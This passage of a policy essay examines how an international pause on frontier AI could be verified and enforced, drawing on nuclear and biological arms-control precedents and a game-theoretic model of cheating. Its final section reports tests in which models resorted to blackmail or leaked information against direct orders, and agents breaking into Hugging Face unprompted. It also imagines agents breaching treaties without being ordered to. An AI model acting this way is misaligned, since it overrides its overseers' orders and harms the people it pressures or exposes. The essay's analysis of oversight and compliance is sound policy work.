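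The dates are only illustrations, because Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides some of the values behind them. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, which it might not be. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but 68% of attempts would go undetected, so a government afraid of catastrophe would want much more monitoring. The finding that each side gets less warning as the pause goes on, if compute keeps growing, is more reliable than the dates. A treaty could counter this by limiting chip production as well as chip use. Without such a limit, the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a research group, would need much cheaper monitoring, or a larger gain from cooperation, than Gan's main example assumes.

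### Nuclear inspectors and the biological weapons ban

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors check the accounts, install seals and cameras, and take samples. For the most dangerous material, the agency aims to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth within about a month. Ansari thinks AI monitoring should aim for a similar standard, with equipment that reveals tampering even if it can't prevent it.

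The system's worst failure was in Iraq, which accepted inspections of its declared sites while running a large secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. States then agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that accept it. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. AI inspectors couldn't use sampling this way because, unlike uranium and plutonium, a finished training run doesn't leave traces that last for years.

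Nuclear safeguards also apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers allow inspections only at the civilian sites they choose, but an AI agreement would have to begin with inspections in the strongest countries. The closer precedent is New START, which let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the United States had no right to inspect the plant.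 A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

Even inspectors might have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and doesn't need much space. Frontier AI training is more like a nuclear programme for now, because it needs huge sites and scarce equipment. If the compute it needs keeps falling, it will become more like a biological programme, and governments will depend more on defectors and spies to find violations.

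### Responding to a breach

A suspicious reading may only mean a broken sensor, so states would normally consult each other first. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission for such questions in 1972. If talks failed, the injured state could demand extra inspections or take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cutting diplomatic ties. It could also use countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on binding AI agents to international law, gives the example of economic sanctions that would otherwise violate a trade agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate and can't include force. If one side seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other may also suspend or end the treaty.

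The Security Council could do little against the United States or China, because each can veto sanctions. An AI treaty could borrow a rule from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China refused to accept the result. The United States and China would have to agree to such a rule in advance, knowing that it might be used against them.

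Each could also restrict trade on its own. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to threaten "throttling" to encourage China to accept a mutual deal, and a similar threat could later help enforce one. But sanctions work slowly. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and still has nuclear weapons, while Gan's model measures response times in months.

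Resuming development would be a quicker punishment, but the threat deters cheating only if the other side believes it. In Gan's main example, a country does better by restarting than by waiting while its rival advances. In another version, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable in that version only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Governments that most fear a race may therefore need another punishment, such as cutting off chips.

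### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into AI systems. A treaty-following agent would follow its government's instructions unless they would break a particular treaty. If such agents ran a country's data centres, for example, they would refuse to start a prohibited training run. Other governments might then accept fewer intrusive inspections.

The proposal is partly a response to a new kind of cheating. An AI agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without being ordered to, and other states couldn't tell whether its government was responsible. If it were ordered to break a treaty, it would also be less likely than a human official to refuse or to tell a journalist. The article therefore argues that international law should treat these agents' actions as acts of the state that deploys them.

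The technology for treaty-following AI agents isn't ready. The article acknowledges that it is hard to make AI systems reliably obey any set of constraints, and it cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked information despite direct orders not to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Even if developers could build a reliable treaty-following agent, a rival would have to verify that the government was using it, and checks on model use are the hardest kind to carry out. These agents could help a government that intends to comply avoid accidental or unauthorised breaches, but they can't replace inspections of a government that doesn't intend to comply.
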